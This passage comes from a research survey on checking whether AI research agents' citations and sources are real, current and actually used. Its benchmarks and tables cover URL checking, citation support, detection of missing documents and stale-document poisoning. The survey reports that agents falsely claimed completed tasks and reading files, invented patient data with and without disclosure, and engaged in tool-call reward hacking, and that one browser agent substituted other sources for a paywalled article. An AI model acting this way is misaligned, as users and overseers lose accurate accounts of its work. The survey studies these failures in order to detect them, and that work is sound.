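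The researchers then gave three models a small program called urlhealth, which tests a web address and reports whether it is live, dead, probably invented or unknown. The models could call it while answering 435 questions and replace bad addresses before finishing.

| Model | Failed addresses without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
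| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

These are 6- to 79-fold reductions. The figure for GPT-5.1 may be too favorable, since a fuller breakdown lists 0.6% of its addresses as dead and another 1.8% as probably invented. A model also has to act on the tool's results. In an earlier trial, the small model gpt-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers were still bad.

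urlhealth tests only whether a page opens. A model could satisfy it by replacing an invented address with a real page that doesn't support the claim. That would turn an error anyone can find with one click into one that takes careful reading.

Many references, such as those in academic papers, have no link to test. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how well checkers distinguish real references from fake ones. It contains 6,475 real references and 2,967 fakes. Of the fakes, 2,500 are genuine references altered by, for example, changing a word in the title, adding an author or moving the year, so a "fake" can be a real paper with the wrong details. The other 467 are errors found in real manuscripts.

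They also built their own checker, in which several models extract the details of a reference, search the web and scholarly databases, and compare the results. The table gives the share of fake references each checker caught and, in brackets, the share of real references it wrongly flagged.

| Checker | Altered references | References from real manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own system | 97% (4%) | 95% (5%) |
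| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% (14%) | 75% (14%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% (94%) | 75% (26%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% (0%) | 78% (48%) |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 72% (17%) | 72% (47%) |

GPT-5.2 flagged no genuine references as fake in the altered set, but it flagged nearly half of those from real manuscripts, where entries are often messy or incomplete. Shi and colleagues argue that their altered references behave like real errors. But their statistical test compares only how many fakes GPTZero caught in each set, and the large differences are in the false alarms.

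As with the automatic rules for spotting bad tool results, even a low false alarm rate causes trouble when faults are rare. If 1% of references were fake, about five in six of the references CiteAudit's system flagged would be real. A journal could use the system to decide which references an editor should look up, but not to reject papers automatically.

Checking references while writing may work better than detecting fakes later. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit of 49 papers written by one AI system whose process includes a reference check. The audit found that none of the 1,814 references was invented.

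### Real pages that don't support the claim

A working link to a relevant page is a poor guide to whether the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on questions drawn from a set of 130. A program split the reports into sentences and paired each sentence with its links. Other software fetched the linked pages, and a model judged whether each page was on the subject and whether it supported the claim. The researchers calibrated this model by reviewing 50 to 100 of the judgements by hand.

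| Model | Link opens | Page on the subject | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were on the subject, but the cited pages supported the claims 39% to 77% of the time. The three open models mostly failed earlier, producing a cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

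When the researchers let the models search more, raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, support (the last column) fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The other two measures stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model with many sources has trouble keeping track of which fact came from which page. If so, a long list of working links doesn't show that a report is reliable.

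The paper calls the last measure factual accuracy, which is a little misleading. A claim scores zero if the page contradicts it or doesn't mention it, or if the judge is uncertain, so some failures are true statements with the wrong link. The method may also be too strict. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it, which may include sentences the link wasn't meant to cover. The relevance judge received only 5,000 characters of each page. If the support judge worked from the same text, it would have missed facts further down a long page.

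A claim can be supported by the cited page and still be false if the page is wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from the claim to the citation, to the passage, to the reliability of the source.

### Tracing an unsupported sentence to its origin

Checking a report against its sources can reveal an unsupported sentence, but not why the system wrote it. Many research systems divide the work among several agents, and any of them can introduce the error. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the agent responsible and applies it to three open-source systems, including Nvidia's AI-Q. In AI-Q, a planner drafts an outline, searchers collect and summarise passages, researchers write notes from those, and an orchestrator writes the final report.

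The method starts with the agent that wrote the final sentence and compares the sentence with what that agent received. It asks, in order:

- Does the agent's input support the sentence? If not, the agent made it up.
- Does the support come from input that has citations? If not, the agent relied on uncited material.
- Does the sentence carry the citations it needs? If not, the agent dropped some or all of them.

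If the agent passes all three, the method moves back to whichever agent supplied the supporting text and repeats the questions. It stops when it finds an error or reaches an original document.

In the rental car example, suppose a researcher's note gives the limit for repairs abroad as 14 days, with a citation, and the orchestrator copies this faithfully. The orchestrator passes the check, so the method checks the researcher next. The researcher's input was a passage that gives the limit as 7 days, so the researcher introduced the error.

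The researchers ran each system on 20 questions and traced the unsupported sentences in its final reports.

| System | Orchestrator | Reporter | Researcher | Searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 84.7% | No such agent | 14.8% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | 52.6% | 47.4% | None | None |
| TrajectoryKit | 100% | No such agent | None | None |

About 70% of the errors that AI-Q's orchestrator introduced were missing or inadequate citations, and the rest were statements that its input didn't support. AI-Q's planner accounted for none of the errors. In MS-Agent, the reporter drafts the chapters that the orchestrator later edits.

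In a separate test on sampled sentences, AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% and its orchestrator in 30.9%, so the orchestrator should not be considered the least reliable agent. The tracing method misses some of the researcher's mistakes because they never reach the report. It also works backwards and stops at the first error, so when both agents mishandled the same sentence, it counts only the orchestrator's mistake.

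The diagnosis did suggest a simple fix. Telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without citations raised the share of claims with adequate citations from 64.5% to 69.6% on 50 questions. This is encouraging, but with standard errors of 3 to 4 points, some of the gain may be due to chance. The automatic labels are also imperfect, since they matched human annotators' labels on only 76% of 50 sentences.

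The method Hirsch and colleagues used requires the log of everything that passed between the agents, so someone who has only the finished report can't use it.

### What the answer can't show

The same limit applies to whether the system read its required inputs. In the insurance claim, a checker who has the missing photograph may find that it does show rear-impact damage. The system's sentence about the photograph then passes all four checks, even though it was a guess. The insurer would be right about this claim but wouldn't learn about the failed upload, which will affect the next claim too.

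*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a real run of this kind. Two leading models judged an agent's plausible answer and scored it at least 0.85 out of 1. The log showed that the agent had never retrieved the document its answer depended on, and Flynt's software, which scores the log as well as the answer, gave it zero. This is a single case, but even careful judges could make this mistake, because a good guess and a well-founded answer can be word for word the same.

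Statements that something doesn't exist are even harder to check. If the system writes that the customer has made no earlier claims, it has no passage to cite, and the checker needs to know which databases the system searched. Statements about the system's own work have the same problem. To find agents that falsely claimed to have read files in full, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave its judge a measured list of the files whose content had reached the agent's context.

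An outside checker may not have access to the sources either. Web pages are mostly public, but the surveyor's report and the customer's policy are private, and the studies of web citations don't cover such documents. A checker inside the insurer could open them, but it would lack some of the independence that makes this view attractive.

### Judges that trust a confident tone

Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so most of these studies use a model as the judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that such judges can be easy to fool. The study looked at customer-service agents that claimed to have completed a task, such as a refund, when the database showed they hadn't. Five models judged 295 conversations under several different instructions.

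Advani measured the judges by AUROC, which is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim of success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best combination of judge and instructions scored 0.64, and giving that judge the full task specification didn't help (0.63). The judges also rated agents that admitted failure as more suspicious than agents that falsely claimed success, apparently because the judges took confident closing language as evidence that the work was done.

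A simple program trained on word patterns in labelled conversations scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. It doesn't understand the conversations, and its score fell to about 0.7 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, so a company would need labelled examples of its own.

Advani also reports that, when each method flags 10% of conversations, the program finds 72% of the false claims and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison favors the program, because the published precision figures imply that false claims made up about 7% of its sample but about 45% of the judge's. If 45 of every 100 conversations contain a false claim, even a perfect judge that flags 10 of them can find only 22% of the false claims. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false claims are, so the better comparison is the program's 0.83 against the judge's 0.64.

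Comparing one sentence with one passage is probably easier than judging a long conversation, so these scores shouldn't be applied to citation checks. But model judges also disagree about citations. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a reported rate of unsupported citations depends on the judge as well as on the answers. It proposes having people label a sample of citations, then setting the judge's threshold so that it flags at least a chosen share, say 90%, of those that are truly unsupported. A weak judge can meet that target only by also flagging many good citations, and the target is reliable only if later citations resemble the labelled ones.

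### When the checker can't open the source

A judge that works only from the text it is given can't obtain a missing source. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that use tools to fetch evidence themselves. Such a judge can do the fourth check properly, but it too may answer without its required input. Shi and colleagues looked into the poor results of some commercial models and found that the models didn't reliably search even when told to.

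Websites also block automated checks. urlhealth labelled 10% to 20% of addresses as unknown, mainly because of paywalls, limits on automated visitors and connection failures. Rao and colleagues reopened 600 such addresses from their main dataset in a real browser, and 89% were live or belonged to working sites that blocked access. Only 0.3% of pages were dead when the site had refused the request with a 403 error code, compared with 48% when the connection had failed.

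A checker that treats every page it can't read as a failed citation will therefore wrongly flag many answers whose citations are genuine. Onweller and colleagues score a page that refuses access as a broken link. CiteAudit's system has only two verdicts, so it counts a reference as fake if its last search can't confirm it. A better record would use four separate verdicts.

| Verdict | When the checker should use it |
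|---|---|
| Supported | It read the passage, and the passage supports the claim |
| Contradicted | It read the passage, and the passage conflicts with the claim |
| Not in the source | It read the whole source and didn't find the claim |
| Could not verify | It couldn't read enough of the source to decide |

An "unverifiable" verdict should include a reason, because "the site refused access" and "the passage is ambiguous" call for different responses. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a judge marked 2.74% of 6,852 citations, or about 188, as unverifiable. In about 45 of these, the judge's explanation mentioned refused access. A person with a subscription could settle many of those 45, but a subscription won't help with an ambiguous passage.

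Keeping the verdicts apart also changes the rates that a checker can honestly report. Suppose it examines 100 citations and finds 60 supported and 20 unsupported, and can't open the other 20. If S, N and U are these three numbers, the true share of supported citations lies between

S / (S + N + U) = 60% and (S + U) / (S + N + U) = 80%.

Counting the unopened pages as false gives the lowest possible figure. Leaving them out gives 60 out of 80, or 75%, which is a fair estimate only if the unopened pages resemble the others, and they often don't. In Rao and colleagues' data, the refusals came mostly from academic publishers, so a checker without subscriptions would judge a medical report largely by its non-academic sources.

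If a page has changed since the system read it, the checker can make a subtler error by comparing the answer with the wrong version. Hirsch and colleagues avoid this by taking the source text from the run's log. A checker without the log can look for an archived copy from the date the system read the page. If there isn't one, and the current page doesn't support the claim, the checker should record "could not verify" and note that the page may have changed.

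## Whether a system can tell that it found an old or different document

Suppose the insurer keeps its policies in a searchable collection and nobody has added the driver's new one yet. The system searches for her policy and gets last year's, the closest match. The tool returns a success status because the search ran normally, and the log shows that a policy reached the context. The model can quote a clause from that policy, and a checker who opens the cited document will find that it does set the customer's share at €250.

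The four views disagree about this kind of miss because a search tool returns its closest matches whether or not the right document is among them. The tool therefore has no error to report and can only predict that the right document is missing. If such predictions are reliable, better tools could solve most of the problem. Otherwise, someone has to specify which document and version the task needs before any software, model or checker can detect that the system found a different one.

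### Taking the answer out of the index

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested how well software can predict a miss and what agents do when told of one. Their tests searched 21 million Wikipedia passages with BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Each agent answered 257 questions from one public set and 300 from another, HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article.

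The agents answered every question twice, once with the complete index and once with a filter. The filter removed all passages from the articles that held the answer, about 30 per question, and any other passage that contained the answer's wording. The next-best passages took their place, so most agents still got five passages per search and couldn't tell from the number of results that any were missing. The researchers scanned all 266,969 passages that the agents saw in the filtered runs and found none with an accepted answer, so a correct answer could only have come from memory.

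With the ordinary tool, the agents gave many wrong answers to these unanswerable questions, and 65% of the invented answers copied words from an irrelevant passage. The researchers then made the tool return a short refusal instead of passages whenever the answer was missing. They did not tell the agents beforehand that the tool could refuse. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions to which each agent answered "unknown" or similar, averaged over the two sets.

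| Agent | Ordinary search | Prompt says to answer "unknown" without evidence | Refusal with an explanation | Refusal that also suggests "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | Not tested | 1% | 5% |

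Having the tool refuse and explain why cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5% for the two Qwen models and Haiku. The tool refused only when the answer was missing, so the refusals did not hurt results on the answerable questions.

The wording made a large difference to how often these three agents answered "unknown". On average, they did so about 79% of the time when given either a bare code (NULL_RESULT) or an empty list. Adding that the index might not contain the information raised this to 84%, and suggesting another query or the answer "unknown" raised it to 92.5%. With a low-confidence warning above the usual passages, the rate was only 29%, compared with 24% without the warning. Dip and colleagues' agents also tended to use a suspect value as long as they could see it.

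Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly ignored the refusals and answered from memory. When a refusal included an explanation, they answered 39% of the questions correctly and about 43% incorrectly. Answering from memory is more defensible for Wikipedia trivia than for an insurance claim, since no model has memorised a customer's new policy. The experiment doesn't show whether these models would be more cautious with private documents. Search-R1, a small model trained to search, was rewarded only for correct answers, never for "unknown". In 72% of its wrong runs after refusals, it reported finding something that no search had returned.

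### Predicting that the answer is missing

Those results assume a tool that always detects when the answer is missing. Chandradevan and colleagues also tested detectors that infer this from the search results. The one that needs the least computation calculates 14 statistics from the list of scores, such as the top score and the gaps below it, and estimates whether the search succeeded. Another uses a relevance model that processes the question and each passage together. The one that needs the most computation uses a language model to check every passage, discards those that can't support an answer, and makes the tool refuse if none remain.

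The researchers used separate questions to set thresholds for the detectors that need less compute, so that the tool would wrongly refuse at most 5% of answerable questions, or 10% in a looser version. These results are for Qwen3-8B, and the second figure in each pair is for HotpotQA.

| Detector | Refused when the answer was missing | Refused when the answer was there | Agent said "unknown" when the answer was missing |
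|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 15%, 12% |
| Score statistics | 16%, 37% | 5%, 7% | 26%, 26% |
| Relevance model, strict | 26%, 39% | 4%, 6% | 29%, 32% |
| Relevance model, loose | 46%, 61% | 8%, 11% | 45%, 45% |
| Language model as judge | 61%, 71% | 28%, 34% | 54%, 57% |
| Perfect detector | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 91%, 97% |

No detector comes close to the perfect one without many false refusals. If the answer were missing for 100 of 1,000 questions like those in the first set, the loose relevance model would correctly refuse about 46 and wrongly refuse about 74. The judge would correctly refuse about 61 and wrongly refuse about 256.

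An agent that searches more often triggers more false refusals. The score statistics caused false refusals on 12% to 14% of Haiku's answerable questions, compared with 5% to 7% of Qwen3-8B's, probably because Haiku ran several searches per question and each one could trigger a false alarm. With the judge, Haiku's accuracy on answerable HotpotQA questions fell from 54% to 45%.

The detector is the weak part for agents that obey a refusal, but even a perfect detector would achieve little for Sonnet and Opus on questions of this kind.

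### Why a high score doesn't identify a document

Much search software converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers and scores how close the lists are. Many systems then accept any passage that scores above a fixed threshold. The score measures similarity of meaning, and two policies for the same car may differ in only a few dates and amounts, so both will score highly for a question about the customer's share.

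*The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) tested how well the top score separates successful searches from failed ones, using 11 search methods and 28 datasets. On AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5, the best methods reached about 0.75 when the task was only to match a subject. On questions with logical conditions, every method scored between 0.52 and 0.61. Performance was also poor on questions that depended on time, where one method scored 0.54.

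The gap between the top score and the scores below it is a better guide than the top score alone. Suppose one search returns scores of 0.85, 0.62 and 0.60, and another returns 0.85, 0.84 and 0.84. The top scores are equal, but only in the first search does one passage stand out. When a system answered only the tenth of questions with the largest gaps, 74.1% of its answers were correct. Choosing questions by top score gave 65.8%, hardly better than the 63.5% it got by answering every question.

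Even the gap between the top two scores could mislead the insurer. If the collection holds only last year's policy, that policy will score well above other customers' documents, and the search will look successful. If it holds both years' policies, they will score almost the same, so a search that found the right one will look doubtful.

*Your Retriever Already Knows* (Veselý, Průšek and Franc, 2026) reports the most promising results. The researchers combined 24 measurements, mostly of the shape of the score list, and trained a separate predictor for each of eight document collections. The average AUROC was 0.856, and each prediction took 2 milliseconds. A language model that read the retrieved pages took about six seconds and had an AUROC of only 0.649, because it often reported high confidence when the search had failed.

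The predictors were much weaker on collections left out of training, where their average fell to 0.706. A predictor for documents from the Czech nuclear regulator separated answerable questions from those on topics absent from the collection with an AUROC of 0.934, but GPT-4o had written the questions. Absent topics are also much easier to detect than an old version of the right document.

### When the passage contains an answer

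Another approach is to check whether the retrieved text is enough to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define a context as sufficient if someone could use it to give a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient for "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

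Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition correctly to 93% of 115 difficult examples that people had labelled. It didn't need the true answer, so the test can be used in a live system. But this also means that a context can be sufficient and wrong. For example, last year's policy passes the test because it gives a definite figure for the customer's share, even if that figure is out of date.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with a plausible wrong one. The correct response was to decline to answer, but prompting small models to do so didn't work. An outdated policy is very similar to such a passage, except that its answer used to be right.

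### How a fresh download can be old

A document has several dates, and software often checks the wrong one. Suppose the insurer's system needs an exchange rate and uses it at 3 pm on Monday.

| Date | In the example | Age at 3 pm on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| What the content describes | The rate at 5 pm on Friday | 70 hours |
| Publication | The bank posted it at 9 am on Saturday | 54 hours |
| Fetch | The system downloaded it at 9 am on Monday | 6 hours |

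The simplest test of freshness is

time of use − time the content describes ≤ limit for the task.

This rate fails a 24-hour limit, though it would pass if the software measured its age from the download. The limit has to suit the task and the source. A currency trader may need a rate less than a minute old. An insurer whose bank publishes no rates at weekends needs a limit that allows for the gap, or the system will reject the newest available rate every Monday.

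Downloads can also be old because many websites answer requests from caches, which hold saved copies of their pages. Headers in HTTP, the web's protocol, can help a system detect this. The Age header gives the number of seconds since the original server produced the copy or last confirmed it. Last-Modified gives the time the page last changed, according to the server. An ETag is a label for one version of a page, which a program can send back to ask whether the page has changed.

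HTTP headers such as Last-Modified can help detect an old copy of a page, but they don't show how old the facts on the page are. A site that rebuilds all its pages every night may put a new Last-Modified time on a page with last week's exchange rate. Servers can also leave these headers out.

An age limit doesn't suit a policy at all. An eleven-month-old policy may still be in force, while one issued last month may already have a replacement. The insurer needs to compare the accident date with the period of cover:

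start of cover ≤ date of accident ≤ end of cover.

### Models and outdated documents

A model could in principle make that comparison itself if the dates are in the context. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform rules where the official answer had changed. They first asked models each question with no document. When a model answered correctly, they asked it again with a short statement of the old advice, labelled with its year.

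When the models were not told to trust the document, its old advice overturned 30% of one Llama model's correct answers and 37% of one Qwen model's. Telling the models to follow the document raised these shares to 66% and 75%. The same pattern appears in the tool experiment by Sethi and colleagues, where dishonest answers to outdated tool data rose from 7.0% to 18.6% when the prompt told the model to rely on the tool's value. A stronger model can be just as vulnerable. In a stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it.

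Companies give such instructions for good reason, since the document is usually more current than the model's memory. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied up-to-date documents, the models followed them in 97% to 100% of trials. The models generally relied on documents and were bad at recognising the exceptions.

The researchers tested whether dates would help in 50 cases where an official source showed when the old advice had stopped applying. Changing only the date on which the model was supposedly answering had little effect. After they also stated when the advice stopped applying, the large Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The large Llama model switched in 47 cases when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

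For the insurer, this suggests passing "cover ended on 28 February 2026" to the model along with the policy, instead of relying on the date at the top. That's easy with a policy, which normally states its end date. A medical guideline can't include the date of a replacement that nobody has written yet, so someone has to record that date later and link it to the old text.

Search software can also favour newer documents. In *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information, searches that ignored time returned outdated passages slightly more often than current ones. Ahmed and colleagues tested a date-aware ranking method on sets of one current and two outdated documents. When the dates were accurate, it reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The reduction was small without dates, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top.

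### When something else replaces the required document

A substitute document is a different problem from an old one, because it may be completely up to date. An abstract is as recent as its paper but leaves out most of the details. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested AI tools on how many of 102 articles about the Spanish plume, a weather pattern, they could find. Some of the articles mention the term only in the body, so a search of titles, abstracts and keywords can't find them. A system that opens the full paper may still not read all of it. When the agents in *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) opened a full paper, they typically saw about 41% of the body because of a 12,000-character limit.

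AI systems can also substitute other sources for a news article. Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* describes a 2025 test of Atlas, an OpenAI browser with a built-in agent. When asked to summarise an article from PCMag, whose owner was suing OpenAI, Atlas combined tweets about the article, syndicated copies and other coverage. Of these, only the syndicated copies might have had the same text as the original. In an example from the technology writer Siegler, the assistant said it couldn't access the article and offered a summary based on other coverage, which let the user decide whether that was enough.

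The most serious substitutes are invented data. *GenoMAS* (2025) describes an AI system that analyses genetic data and was given the task of comparing people with and without clogged arteries. In one dataset, it couldn't read the patients' medical details. It labelled a random 40% of the samples as patients with the disease and gave everyone a random age between 40 and 80. The researchers found invented data in only two datasets. The system disclosed this in its notes both times, but anyone who read only the results would have had no reason to suspect it.

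*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tests honesty in AI research agents, and some of its tasks lack data that the analysis needs. The researchers ran the agents 63 times with instructions that pressed them to produce a complete report and 63 times without those instructions.

| Instructions | Runs with invented data | Runs with invented data that the agent didn't disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to complete the report | 57.1% | 20.6% |
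| No such pressure | 55.6% | 3.2% |

Removing the pressure hardly changed how often the agents invented data, but it made them much more likely to disclose it. The number of runs with undisclosed invented data fell from 13 to 2. So a developer can get more honest reports by changing the instructions, but has to find another way to stop agents from inventing data.

Developers can use software to forbid agents from making up data they couldn't retrieve. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on AI agents for earth science, reports that developers caught agents filling variables with random numbers after failed downloads. A program now checks the agents' code and stops the run if it finds this pattern. A tool that can't reach its real source must also return a failure that names what is missing.

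### Comparing what arrived with what the task needs

When the task names its document, software doesn't have to predict anything from search scores. It can compare the document that arrived with the one on the list, using four properties:

- **Identifier.** A policy number or the DOI of a paper shows which work it is. An abstract and the full paper often share a DOI, so a match isn't enough.
- **Version.** An edition number or a period of cover distinguishes this year's policy from last year's.
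- **Extent.** The number of pages or sections distinguishes a report from its summary.
- **Hash.** If the document's owner supplies a hash of the right file, a match confirms that this file arrived.

The check needs a trustworthy source for the expected values, separate from the document being checked. If the software copied them from whatever document arrived, every document would match. An insurer can look up in its policy system which version covered the car on the date of the accident. The surveyor can send the page count and hash separately from the report. A receipt that records which version of the policy the system used doesn't show whether that version was the right one.

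The two doubtful documents in the insurance claim fail different checks. Suppose the renewed policy kept its old number and the surveyor put the same reference on both the summary and the 62-page report.

| Check | Last year's policy | One-page summary |
|---|---|---|
| Enough text to answer from | Pass: it gives a customer's share | Pass: it gives the surveyor's conclusion |
| Identifier | Pass | Pass |
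| Freshness | Fail: cover ended before the accident | Pass: the surveyor wrote both on the same day |
| Version | Fail: last year's edition | No edition number to compare |
| Extent | Pass: all pages are there | Fail: 1 page out of 62 |

An insurer needs to check both freshness and page counts. With only the freshness check, it would miss the rust that appears in the full report, and with only the page count, it would pay €250 too much. Software can run both checks without a language model, but it should run them on the documents themselves. The discarded filters that Li and colleagues found show that a service can ignore part of a search request, so a request for this year's policies may return last year's.

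A declared substitute can be acceptable if the answer claims no more than the substitute supports. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026), a review of research on academic ebooks, records whether the researchers read each source in full, read only its abstract, or saw it described in another paper. When they had only an abstract, they said so and reported what it stated. They didn't use results they had seen only in another paper's summary as evidence.

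By that standard, the insurer's system could write that the surveyor's summary supports the claim, and disclose that the system hasn't seen the full report. It couldn't write that the car had no earlier damage, because a one-page summary may not mention it. Last year's policy is a poor substitute even with a disclosure, since the amount it gives may have changed. Invented data can help test whether a program runs, but it can't support any finding about real patients.

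### What would settle whether misses are predictable

Identity checks can't help when nobody knows in advance which document holds the answer. The system then has to predict whether its search found the right document, and experiments so far leave out the hardest cases. Chandradevan and colleagues removed every passage that contained the answer, so the remaining text rarely offered a convincing alternative. A better test would remove the current version of a document and leave the old one, or remove a report and leave its summary. The detector would have to catch these cases without rejecting searches that found the right document.

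The questions should come from real users. Chandradevan and colleagues used public question sets and one keyword index, and Veselý and colleagues had no live queries from the nuclear regulator. Researchers should also set the detector's threshold before testing it on a new collection, because performance fell so much on unfamiliar material. They should report how often the right document is missing in normal use.

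Someone would also need to read the retrieved passages to decide which searches failed. Many benchmarks list the passages that count as relevant, but the lists are incomplete, so a search that finds a good unlisted passage counts as a miss. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026), the standard labels made three models look almost no better than chance at recognising insufficient text (AUROC of 0.50 to 0.54). With labels based on what the passages contained, two of them scored 0.72 and 0.68.

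Even on easier misses, today's detectors are far from accurate enough to justify leaving this problem to the search tool. An organisation that knows which document it needs is therefore better off naming it and checking its identity than relying on a search score. The case for leaving the problem to the search tool would be strong if a detector caught nine in ten old versions on such a test and wrongly refused only one or two good searches in a hundred.

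## Whether opening a source shows that the answer used it

Suppose the system receives the right policy, all of it enters the context, and the system deducts €500, citing the clause that sets the customer's share at €500. The manifest has no gaps, and a checker who reads the clause will find nothing wrong. But €500 may also be the usual figure for policies of this kind, so the model could have written it without relying on the clause. This customer loses nothing if that happened, but the system might also deduct €500 for a customer whose policy sets the share at €300.

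People who rely on records argue that logged access is the fact that anyone can prove, since what happens inside the model is a matter of inference. Critics reply that a system can open a document and answer from memory, so a complete log may describe work that had no effect. They are really arguing about different claims:

- **Access:** the policy's content reached the context.
- **Support:** the policy agrees with the answer.
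- **Influence:** without the policy, or with a different one, the answer would have been different.

A system can open the right policy and still misquote it, so access doesn't guarantee support. If it correctly guesses what a missing photograph shows, the photograph supports the answer even though the system never accessed it. Even if the system opened a source that supports the €500 figure, that source may not have influenced the answer, and neither a log nor a citation check would reveal that. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) applies the same distinction to citations. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, but faithful only if the answer causally depended on the source. If a model already knows an answer and then finds a document that agrees with it, the citation is correct but not faithful.

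### Rewarding searches that the answer doesn't need

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, argue that ordinary training can produce agents that search without using what they find. Developers often train research agents with a reward of this form:

R = λ × R_format + (1 − λ) × R_answer

The first term scores whether the agent wrote its tool calls correctly, the second scores the final answer, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither term depends on what the tools returned. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the agent can name Australia's capital without searching. If it searches and answers "Canberra", it earns 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 whether or not it reads the results, so training doesn't favour reading them. The researchers call it *tool-call hacking* when an agent earns a high reward with well-formed calls and right answers but its reasoning doesn't depend on the content of the replies.

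Their remedy makes the agent commit itself at each step. The software gives every returned snippet an identifier. Before it continues, the agent must state whether the last results were helpful and, if they were, cite the snippets it is relying on. The reward is the average of three scores:

- **Citation.** A step scores +1 if the statement is well formed and consistent and the cited snippets exist, and −1 otherwise.
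- **Evidence swap.** The training software replaces cited snippets with text on an unrelated topic and measures the agent's probability of still calling the results helpful. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.88 earns only 0.02. If the agent had called the results unhelpful, the software inserts a relevant-looking snippet and rewards a rise.
- **Answer.** Early in training, this score depends mostly on whether the cited snippets support the answer. As the agent improves, correctness counts for more.

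Ma and colleagues kept the structure of a tool's reply but replaced its text with the single word "content". DeepResearcher, an agent trained with the usual rewards, wrote that it had found the information and went on to its next check. The Proof-of-Use agent marked the reply as unhelpful, cited nothing and tried another tool. The researchers report the same contrast across queries but give no rates.

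They also retrained DeepResearcher with the same tools as their own agent and compared the two on seven sets of questions. A language model scored the answers.

| Question set | DeepResearcher, same tools | Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (used in training) | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| 2Wiki (used in training) | 67.4 | 78.0 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 82.1 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 26.5 | 34.1 |
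| Bamboogle | 70.4 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 54.5 | 61.2 |

The new agent also scored higher with this judge than the paper's other baselines on all seven sets, but another agent beat it on three of them in word overlap with the reference answers. When an irrelevant tool was added, the new agent's score on one set of biomedical questions fell only from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

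These results are good, but they measure accuracy, and an agent can become more accurate without depending more on its sources. The retrained DeepResearcher sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that opens pages. The researchers treat this as a symptom of tool-call hacking, though an agent could overuse one tool and still read everything it returns. The evidence swap tests whether the agent notices that its snippets have become useless, which isn't quite the same as whether the final answer depends on them. Counting how often the final answer changed when the evidence did would have tested that dependence more directly.

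It's also unclear how much training on answer rewards contributes to this problem. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, compared three search agents trained on answer rewards with the model they all started from. They copied four words from a model's own sentence into a passage it hadn't cited, then asked the question again with the original source still available. The starting model moved its citation to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. The trained agents did so at about the same rates, in a study large enough to detect a difference of roughly seven percentage points.

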